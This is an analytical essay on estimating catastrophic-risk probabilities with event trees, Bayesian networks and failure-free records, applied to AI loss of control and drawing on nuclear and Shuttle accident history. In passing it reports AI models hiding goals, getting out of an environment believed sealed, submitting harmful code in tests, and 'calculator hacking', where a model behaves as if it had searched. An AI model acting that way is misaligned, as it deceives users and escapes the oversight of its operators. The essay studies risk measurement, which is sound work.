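A preprint from June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, shows what independence does to a complete model. It uses a bow-tie to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side has six threats, such as a model that improves itself, a model that hides its real goals, and malicious use. Each threat has a base probability and two or three barriers with their own failure probabilities. The probability of losing control is the sum over the six paths:

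P = sum of (threat probability × product of its barriers' q's).

For the model that hides its goals, the most likely values are 0.2 for the threat and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 for the barriers, which multiply to 0.027. The six paths add up to 0.124.

Every input has a triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. A Monte Carlo simulation of 1,000 draws gives a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

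That interval is very narrow for a forecast to 2070. One of the preprint's sources gives a range of 10% to 80% for a similar scenario. Most of the narrowness comes from drawing each of the 23 inputs independently, though the preprint attributes it to the model's consistency. In any one draw, some inputs are high and others are low, so their effects largely cancel. The result for a single path has a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean, and adding six independent paths together reduces that to about 9%. More draws would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely but would not widen it.

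The inputs are unlikely to be independent, because several describe the same barrier on different paths. Four barriers, including limits on computing power and "scalable alignment techniques", fill 10 of the 17 barrier positions. The simulation can therefore draw a high failure rate for a barrier on one path and a low rate for the same barrier on another.

The preprint publishes its inputs, so anyone can recalculate the result under other assumptions.

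| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs vary independently | 90% interval of about 11% to 15% |
| All inputs are high or low together | 90% interval of about 6% to 23% |
| Barriers on each path fail on the same occasions as far as their q's allow | Central estimate of about 38% |

Perfect dependence is as unrealistic as independence, and the truth probably lies between them. But the preprint's sensitivity test already produces estimates outside its interval. Setting only the six threat probabilities to the low or high ends of their ranges changes the result to 8.2% or 17.9%.

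The second and third rows describe different errors. If experts are too optimistic about all barriers, the interval is too narrow. If the barriers fail on the same occasions, the central estimate is too low, even if the experts are right about each barrier. The preprint explicitly assumes independence and warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but it models neither error.

The preprint also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but at the top of their ranges they add up to 1.28. Some of the base probabilities draw on published estimates of the chance of extinction or catastrophe from AI. Those estimates presumably already allow for safeguards, so multiplying them by the probabilities of barrier failure counts the safeguards twice. The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as evidence for the result, but this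 evidence is weak because surveys also supplied inputs.

The severity score has a plainer mistake. According to the abstract, expected severity once humans have lost control is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, which suggests that mitigation mostly works. But the calculation in the methods section multiplies the probability of losing control by the failure probabilities of the later barriers and by a severity from 7 to 10, then adds up the results for six consequences. With the most likely inputs, the sum without the probability of losing control is 14.1. Multiplying by that probability, 0.128, gives 1.8, close to the published score. The score is therefore not conditional on loss of control. It is low mainly because the estimated probability of losing control is low, not because the consequences would be mild.

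The conditional score would be 14.1, which is off the scale, because the probabilities of the six consequences, given loss of control, add up to 1.6. Several consequences can happen together, but the calculation adds their severities as if they were separate end states. In a proper event tree, the conditional probabilities of the end states add up to 1, and the check that the UK Ministry of Defence recommends would have caught the problem.

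### Remedies and their costs

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. It can represent a shared cause directly. For example, suppose 20% of models tend to reason in a biased way, and this affects three branches. The network can include that tendency as one variable with arrows to all three.

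| Branch | With the tendency | Without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model attacks | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| It does not stop itself | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| The monitor misses it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.4%. The network calculates the product separately for the two kinds of model and weights the results: 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.0015 = 7.3%, about five times as much. An event tree with the right conditional probabilities would give the same answer, but the analyst would need to know that the monitor misses 72% of the attacks that reach it, not 24%. The network derives that number from the shared cause. It can also update every branch when there is new evidence about one.

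However, the tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give well-calibrated values for such tables and that a standard network cannot contain feedback loops.

Another remedy is to keep the tree and specify the correlation between each pair of inputs in the Monte Carlo simulation. A tree with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs need 10 correlations and ten need 45. There is little evidence for most of these correlations, and they must also be compatible with each other. For instance, three inputs cannot all have a correlation of −0.9 with one another, because if A and C both tend to be high when B is low, then A and C must tend to be high together. Jackson and colleagues warn that the correlations can be so uncertain that they defeat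 the purpose of adding them.

They see this as a practical argument for fewer parameters. A direct count of a whole sequence, used as one branch, already includes any dependence between the steps. The drawback is that the tree no longer shows which safeguard to improve, and the count becomes outdated when any step changes.

When there is no evidence about dependence, the analyst can still report how much it matters. The probability that several safeguards all fail cannot exceed the smallest of their q's. For three safeguards that each have a q of 0.1, this upper limit is 0.1, compared with 0.001 under independence. If a decision would be the same at both values, nobody needs to estimate the correlations. Otherwise, β is probably the next thing to study.

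### The objection from systems theory

Some safety engineers think event trees have a more basic problem than missing correlations. They argue that accidents arise from inadequate control of a whole system, and that it is a mistake to model them as a chain of failures. The theory behind this view is Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding hazards with it.

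Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply STPA to AI. In STPA, a controller, such as the staff who run an AI service, acts on a process to try to keep it within safe limits, and relies on feedback to know what state the process is in. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure and asks how each control action could be unsafe. The staff might fail to stop a model when they should, stop it when they shouldn't, act too late, or continue the action for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because it can act much faster than the people controlling it.

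Their central point is that a loss can occur while every component works as intended. Anthropic's incidents nearly fit this description. The models worked on the exercise they had been given and the test ran normally, but the people in charge believed the environment was sealed and got no feedback showing otherwise. An analyst looking for broken parts might never have drawn an event tree that starts with an open connection.

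One reply is that an event tree can include branches in which nothing breaks. "Staff decide to let the run continue" is a valid branch, and its probability can be high even when the staff follow their procedures. STPA could help an analyst find such branches, and the tree could then be used to estimate how often they lead to harm. STPA does not itself produce a frequency. It also cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis technique can. They did not compare their framework with alternatives, and they worked it out only for a simple control structure, which left out both systems with several interacting agents and models that change their own training.

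The reply works well for a single type of intrusion that lasts hours or days. It is less convincing for loss of control over decades, because the controls would change in response to events and to each other. Commercial pressure might weaken testing, monitoring and emergency response at the same time. If it raised q for each of the three from 0.1 to 0.2, F would rise eightfold, and a tree built on the old failure counts would not show the increase.

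## How event-tree estimates compared with real accidents

Missing sequences and shared causes usually make F too low, but only records of real accidents can show by how much. Nuclear power and spaceflight both have such records. WASH-1400, the 1975 study that established the method, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way (one per 100,000 to one per 4,000).

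### The Lewis review

In 1977, after a senior congressman expressed misgivings about WASH-1400, the NRC appointed seven experts to review it, including past critics and defenders. The group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that its range was too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

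Reviewers found some errors that made WASH-1400's estimate too high and others that made it too low, and nobody could say which were larger. The estimate was too high because the report did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and because it adopted many cautious assumptions from regulation. Its weak treatment of common-cause failures lowered the estimate, as did any accident sequences missing from its list.

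The calculation for control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, illustrates the problem with common causes. A single rod fails to enter the core with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If three neighbouring rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If 1% of single failures disable all three, it is 10⁻⁶. WASH-1400 took the geometric mean of these two bounds:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

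The ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, because the lower bound was absurdly low.

They also compared WASH-1400's estimate for the whole shutdown system with experience. A test at a reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, half the test interval is two weeks, so the λT/2 formula for undetected faults gives

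q ≈ (1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 0.00006,

or four to five times WASH-1400's figure. A single failure is thin evidence for a factor of that size, but it does suggest that the error was on the dangerous side.

The estimates were also uncertain because the team had analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100. Many of the others lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated probability of a core melt tenfold in one type of accident.

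Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member of the group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever establish with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that no one could measure whether they were.

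On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In a 1975 press release, the NRC had described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. It still supported wider use of event trees, and it allowed its staff to compare designs and rank accident sequences if they took account of the criticisms. Staff could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and either quantified the uncertainty or could support a cautious analysis.

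### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, and at WASH-1400's rate, the chance of a core melt in that much operation was only 2%.

Defenders of WASH-1400 can point out that it had identified this type of accident. It had concluded that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of the normal water supply) were important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this.

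WASH-1400 had identified this type of accident, but its probability estimate was flawed because it omitted an important cause of failure. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment. WASH-1400 had not included this factor when estimating the probability that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core.

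### Counting core melts

Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate WASH-1400 estimated. Other ways of counting give different rates.

| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
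| The three accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Each of Fukushima's three melted reactors separately | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| The three accidents and three smaller ones with some melted fuel | 6 | 15,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The first two accidents only | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| American plants only | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Only accidents from risks already known | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

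Even the first row doesn't prove that WASH-1400 was wrong. The 95% Poisson interval for three accidents runs from one in 24,000 to one in 1,700, which just includes WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000. If that had been the true rate, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 4%.

Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes the estimate look much worse, but one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so they are roughly one piece of evidence. The count of five is still useful for estimating how many reactors will melt, because common causes are part of that risk. The smaller accidents in the third row happened at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Whether to include them depends on how much fuel has to melt for an accident to count.

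The rate of one in 2,000 is biased upwards because its period ends around the time of an accident. Ending the period just before Chernobyl would have roughly halved the rate. WASH-1400 covered only American plants, which makes them the fairest comparison in one respect. But they had only one accident, so the uncertainty interval for their rate runs from one in 160,000 to one in 700. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design unlike any in the study. Excluding the accident without also excluding the operating years of similar reactors would make the rate too low.

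The last row is the most favourable to WASH-1400. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as the result of a known risk, and acknowledge that some would dispute even that. The operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Without Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, the rate is close to the estimate. This suggests WASH-1400 may have been roughly right about the risks it included, but people near a reactor are also exposed to the risks it left out. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk in 1975 was probably 4 to 10 times the WASH-1400 figure.

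Part of the gap arises because WASH-1400 used a median, whereas an observed rate is better compared with a mean. For a lognormal distribution with the study's own uncertainty factor of 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about one in 12,000. With the same median and a factor of 15, the mean would have been one in 5,000, the same as the worldwide rate. Lewis and colleagues' criticism that the range was too narrow was therefore also a reason to expect more accidents.

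Later studies of existing American plants have mostly estimated between one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000, much like WASH-1400. Estimates for new designs are often below one in a million, at least 200 times lower than the worldwide rate of one in 5,000. The comparison is not entirely fair, because that rate comes from older reactors and new designs have additional safeguards. But the new estimates are also practically untestable. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million reactor-years without a core melt, 200 times the experience available to Benjamin and colleagues.

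### Critics and defenders

Downer and Ramana (2021), in *Empires built on sand*, studied the NRC's contested approval of the AP1000 reactor design. They argue that many people misunderstand reactor safety assessments, which rest on different foundations from most engineering. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a serious error in an aircraft's calculated failure rate soon becomes visible, whereas a similar error for a reactor could go unnoticed for decades.

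Confidence in the assessments also persisted after Fukushima. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* reports that the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, less than a year after the accident, and two more in South Carolina a month later.

One correct reply to the critics is that an accident doesn't show that nuclear estimates are uniquely unreliable, because every bridge, dam and aircraft that failed had also come with an assurance that it was safe. But nuclear estimates are still harder to check than estimates for bridges, because engineers have enough bridges, and enough bridge failures, to learn from and correct their methods.

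The power industry's own research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had also reviewed WASH-1400. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* claims that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and were probably quite pessimistic. The worldwide record suggests an error close to that limit, and gives no sign that the results were pessimistic.

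A better defence of event trees is that reviewers can check and correct the assumptions once they are written down. Reviewers could find the error in the control-rod calculation because the team had published the bounds and the formula. If the team had given only an expert's estimate of 10⁻⁹, reviewers would have had nothing to check. But reviewers also need clear writing, and Lewis and colleagues found much of WASH-1400 so hard to follow that it obstructed peer review.

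### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the probability of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that management's figure implied that a shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one loss.

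NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate is well inside this interval. If management's figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with any risk of loss up to about 12% per flight, a range that includes both estimates.

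NASA management's figure didn't come from an event tree, so it isn't evidence against the method. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic analysis contributed to the accident. NASA relied mainly on careful design and engineering judgement. Some analysts did make quantitative estimates, and Benjamin and colleagues compare these with a later calculation for the first flight.

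| Estimate | Probability of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Limited study, 1985 | 1 in 131 |
| Limited study, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full model, after Columbia | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight, calculated in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

The hindsight figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). Hamlin used NASA's full model, built from fault trees and event trees, and the knowledge from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at earlier dates. Among the earlier analyses, only Weatherwax's came within a factor of three of Hamlin's estimate for the first flight.

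The hindsight estimate is also the output of a model, and published versions differ slightly. A newspaper report reproduced by collectSPACE gives a 1 in 9 chance of losing the Shuttle on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights is 2.6. NASA lost one Shuttle, and the chance of losing one or none would have been 25%, so the record is compatible with the estimate but doesn't confirm it. In the same report, John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said "there was no way to know at the time".

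### Why new systems are the hardest to estimate

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. After a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia, further changes reduced the risk by about 35%. Over the whole programme, the risk fell by almost a factor of ten.

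Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed analysis would have found without the lessons of the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an analysis would have found, so about 80% of the risk came from causes that analysts had missed or underrated. By the 87th flight, the ratio had fallen to three, and these causes made up two thirds of the risk.

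Engineers had seen booster-seal damage on flights before the Challenger accident and foam strikes on flights before the Columbia accident. An analyst could have included both in an event tree and still underrated them, getting a very low F, by treating each safe return as evidence that the damage was harmless.

Unmanned rockets show a similar pattern. The total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were nearly equal for Delta, because it reused the design of an earlier rocket, Thor, whose weaknesses had already shown up in five failures in its first ten launches. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk of a new launch system typically halves after about 40 flights. Hamlin's steps show why that rule shouldn't be applied automatically, since flights reduce the risk only if they reveal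 a cause of failure and somebody removes it.

An analyst of a new system therefore has the least data when the risk is highest, which is also when the event tree is most likely to omit important accident sequences. AI models may never really leave this early phase, because developers replace them every few months. A new model that behaves much like its predecessor may be more like Delta than Molniya, but the analyst has to establish that similarity by testing.

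### Absolute frequencies, rankings and weak points

The record least supports using an event tree's F as an absolute frequency. Benjamin and colleagues respond by adding a margin for unknown and underrated risks. Multiplying WASH-1400's one in 20,000 by a margin of 4 to 10 gives one in 5,000 to one in 2,000. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting the original number, but the margin comes from past programmes and could be wrong for a different technology. Where data are very poor, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give bounds and no central estimate.

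Ranking sequences is safer than relying on their absolute frequencies because some errors cancel. Suppose a tree gives small-leak sequences a frequency of 20 per million reactor-years and large-leak sequences 2 per million. If both estimates are too low by a factor of four, small-leak sequences are still ten times as frequent. The ranking can fail when an error affects only one estimate. If the analyst has overlooked that large leaks also disable a backup system, the true frequency of large-leak sequences might be 40 per million.

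The nuclear record gives reasonable support for using event trees to rank risks. WASH-1400's emphasis on small leaks and human error was a better guide to Three Mile Island than its estimate of the overall risk. But Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added negligible risk. Rankings can be badly wrong for a new system, as they were for the Space Shuttle. According to Benjamin and colleagues' reconstruction, an analysis before 1986 would have given low probabilities to the booster failures and debris strikes that made up most of the risk.

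The evidence best supports using event trees to find weak points. WASH-1400 found that a problem with check valves, which should let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the probability of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor it studied. The problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. This didn't require an accurate F, because engineers could confirm the problem by inspecting the valves. NASA later used its full Shuttle model in a similar way. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes the model's purpose as identifying the contributors to risk and helping management decide how to reduce it.

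The event trees of the 1970s revealed the valve problem but not the inadequate instruments at Three Mile Island. Because a tree can miss a serious weakness, finding one is much better evidence than finding none, and analysts have reason to keep looking even when a tree shows none.

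## Estimating without failure data

Many of the incidents people most want to forecast have never happened. Dividing zero incidents by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which is rarely believable, but runs without a failure still put an upper limit on the rate.

### What a clean record can show

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to exp(−np). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

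exp(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand failure-free runs therefore support a claim that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million comparable runs without a single failure. (The two-sided intervals in earlier sections leave 2.5% at each end and would give 3.7/n.)

Even a very safe system can miss that target. If it fails on average once in ten million runs, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million. After one failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

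With a gamma prior, the mean estimate of the failure rate after n failure-free runs is a / (b + n). An optimist might expect one failure in a million runs (a = 0.5, b = 500,000), and a pessimist one in a thousand (a = 0.5, b = 500). The table gives their estimates per million runs.

| Failure-free runs | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
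| 1,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

After 1,000 runs, the two analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of more than 300, so each mostly reflects the analyst's prior. After a million runs they nearly agree, but only because both analysts chose a = 0.5. A third analyst who chose a = 1 would end up with an estimate about twice as high as theirs, and no number of further runs without a failure would correct this.

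*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how often ChatGPT models misbehave, estimates the rate from K cases in N conversations as (K + ½) / (N + 1), which is close to choosing a = 0.5. For no cases in 100,000 conversations, this gives 5 per million, whereas the 95% upper bound is 30 per million. The smaller number is a reasonable central estimate, but an operator who needs to rule out a high rate should use the upper bound.

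### The limit for software

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft control software long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems whose probability of failure must be no more than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

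Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the limit. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but they found that it also needs too much testing. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program, which helps only if the versions fail independently. They found that assumption problematic. This is another example of the common-cause problem, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

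Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, separated building software that reliable from demonstrating that someone has built it. Demonstration is more often the obstacle. They showed how little a clean record supports for an analyst who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of the rate λ is t × exp(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−λs) averaged over that density, which comes to

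t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another 10,000. To be 99% sure that it will run for the next 10,000 hours, the analyst would first need 990,000 hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work. A strong prior could make a claim to meet such a requirement look justified, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior, which somebody has to defend. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

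AI services can get enough use quickly. A service with ten million sessions a day would accumulate three million in about seven hours. But those sessions come after release, when the harm may already be done, and they count as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. They must also be comparable with the sessions the analyst wants to forecast.

### Why old runs lose their value

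A valve maker can sell one design for decades, and how a valve performed last year is good evidence of how an identical one will perform this year. AI developers replace their models within months. For example, the roughly 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues used came from four successive ChatGPT models over the eight months from August 2025 to March 2026.

People also change how they use a model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that, at the median, rates varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. Predictions from public chats collected in 2023 and 2024 were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent traffic.

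A test run is also not always comparable with a real session from the same week. The study's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

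A new attack technique can suddenly make a clean record obsolete. Suppose a safeguard has stopped three million attempts in a row, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at one per million. Then somebody publishes a technique that works 10% of the time, and attackers use it in one attempt in 1,000. The success rate is now 100 per million, even though the old record was accurate for the attempts it covered.

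An analyst who thinks old runs are partly relevant can give them less weight. For example, a previous model may have completed two million runs without an incident and its successor 100,000. If each old run counts as a tenth of a new one, the effective number of runs is 0.1 × 2,000,000 + 100,000 = 300,000.

| Weight of old runs | Effective runs | 95% upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100,000 | 1.4 |
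| 0.1 | 300,000 | 10 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 30 |

If the old runs had included incidents, the analyst would multiply their number by the same weight. When models are replaced repeatedly, the discount also limits how much evidence can accumulate. If each model completes N runs and each replacement divides the weight of all earlier runs by ten, the effective total is N × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …), which never exceeds about 1.11N. Ten generations with two million incident-free runs each would support an upper bound of 1.35 per million, only slightly better than the 1.5 per million that one generation supports.

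The weight of a tenth is a judgement, and some evidence supports a higher value and some a lower one. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates gave a mean score at least as good as Williams and colleagues' simulation, which suggests that old data on common misbehaviour can deserve a fairly high weight. For rarer and more serious conduct, a tenth may be too high, as the jump in attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in AISI's scenarios suggests. Discounting the older model's zero, however heavily, would not have predicted that jump, because discounting widens the range without moving it towards the new rate.

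### Sequences that nobody listed

These bounds apply to an event the analyst has already defined. An event tree covers only the sequences somebody thought of, so even if their frequencies are right, the total is too low by the frequency of the missing sequences. The fraction covered is unknown, but if the listed sequences add up to 12 incidents a year and account for only 60% of all incidents, the true frequency is 12 / 0.6 = 20 a year.

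After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported the view in September 2026 that many current methods may in effect produce lower-bound estimates of risk. Such estimates can still identify the dominant paths to harm or compare two safeguards. They are much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound. Even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack steps, coverage is only partial. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

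A tree's total is not necessarily a lower bound, because analysts often choose cautious values for the branches they include, and these can raise the total by more than the missing sequences lower it. But the two errors need not be the same size, and they were not for the early Shuttle.

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved far too little of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A box marked "other" therefore doesn't solve the problem if an expert estimates its probability while looking at the incomplete tree.

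Past incidents can be used to estimate roughly how much the list misses. If 5 of the last 20 incidents followed a route that was not on the list beforehand, the list covered about 75% of incidents, and the analyst could multiply the total by 20/15, or 1.33. This correction works for common incidents but cannot reveal a catastrophic sequence that would happen once in a thousand years.

Searching for unlisted behaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues used an automated system to search conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. In simulated conversations, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would appear in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and their audit after release found none. That threshold is the 3/n bound for 100,000 conversations. If the system can detect unlisted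 behaviour, a clean audit shows that none is common, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations could easily be missing from the sample.

### Learning from precursors

A precursor is an event that completed part of an accident sequence but stopped before causing harm. Precursors are more common than accidents, and each one contains information about the branches it passed through. The NRC has studied them systematically since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which grew out of the Lewis review.

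NRC staff take a notable event at a reactor, set the equipment that failed to "failed" in the plant's event trees, and calculate the probability that the core would then have melted. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor, and if it is at least one in a thousand, as a significant precursor. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

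Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of the accident frequency:

F ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / exposure.

A fleet might have 20 precursors with a probability of 0.0001 each and two with a probability of 0.01 each in 1,000 reactor-years. These probabilities sum to 0.022, so F is 0.000022 per reactor-year, or one accident in about 45,000 reactor-years. The two worst events contribute 91% of the total, so an analyst should spend most of their effort on estimating those two correctly. If the reporting system missed one of them, the estimate would fall by nearly half.

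The same method works for AI incidents. In AISI's July tests, a human reviewer rejected harmful code that a model had submitted to a public software project. If reviewers miss such code a quarter of the time, that event counts as 0.25 of an incident. Divided by the 122 runs, it adds about 0.2% per run to the estimated incident rate under those test conditions, even though no attack succeeded.

Precursors provide real data on f and the early branches, but not on the branches after the point where every sequence stopped, so the quarter in the example is an assumption. The analyst also needs to know the sequence already, or the precursor will look harmless. Somebody also has to record the precursor, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses in AI are not well documented.

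### Two models of nuclear war

Analysts have tried to estimate the frequency of nuclear war from precursors alone. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That record alone gives an upper bound of 3/77, or about 4% a year, and a rate that high would make nuclear war almost certain within a century.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, tried to narrow down the risk of nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only wars that begin with a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

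| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| f: events that could lead to such a crisis | 0.06 a year | 3 events in 50 years |
| e₁: the event becomes a crisis | 1/3 | 1 of the 3 events |
| e₂: somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
| e₃: full-scale war follows | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years, and multiplying the high values gives 0.005, or once in 200 years. Over a century, these rates give a 2% and a 39% chance of war.

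Hellman's range covers only the uncertainty in the two judged factors. The other two multiply to 1/50, which represents one crisis in 50 years, and a rate based on a single event is very imprecise. Including the ends of the 95% Poisson interval for that count would widen the range to between about once in 200,000 years and once in 36 years. The model also leaves out wars that start in any other way, so in that respect its estimate is a lower bound.

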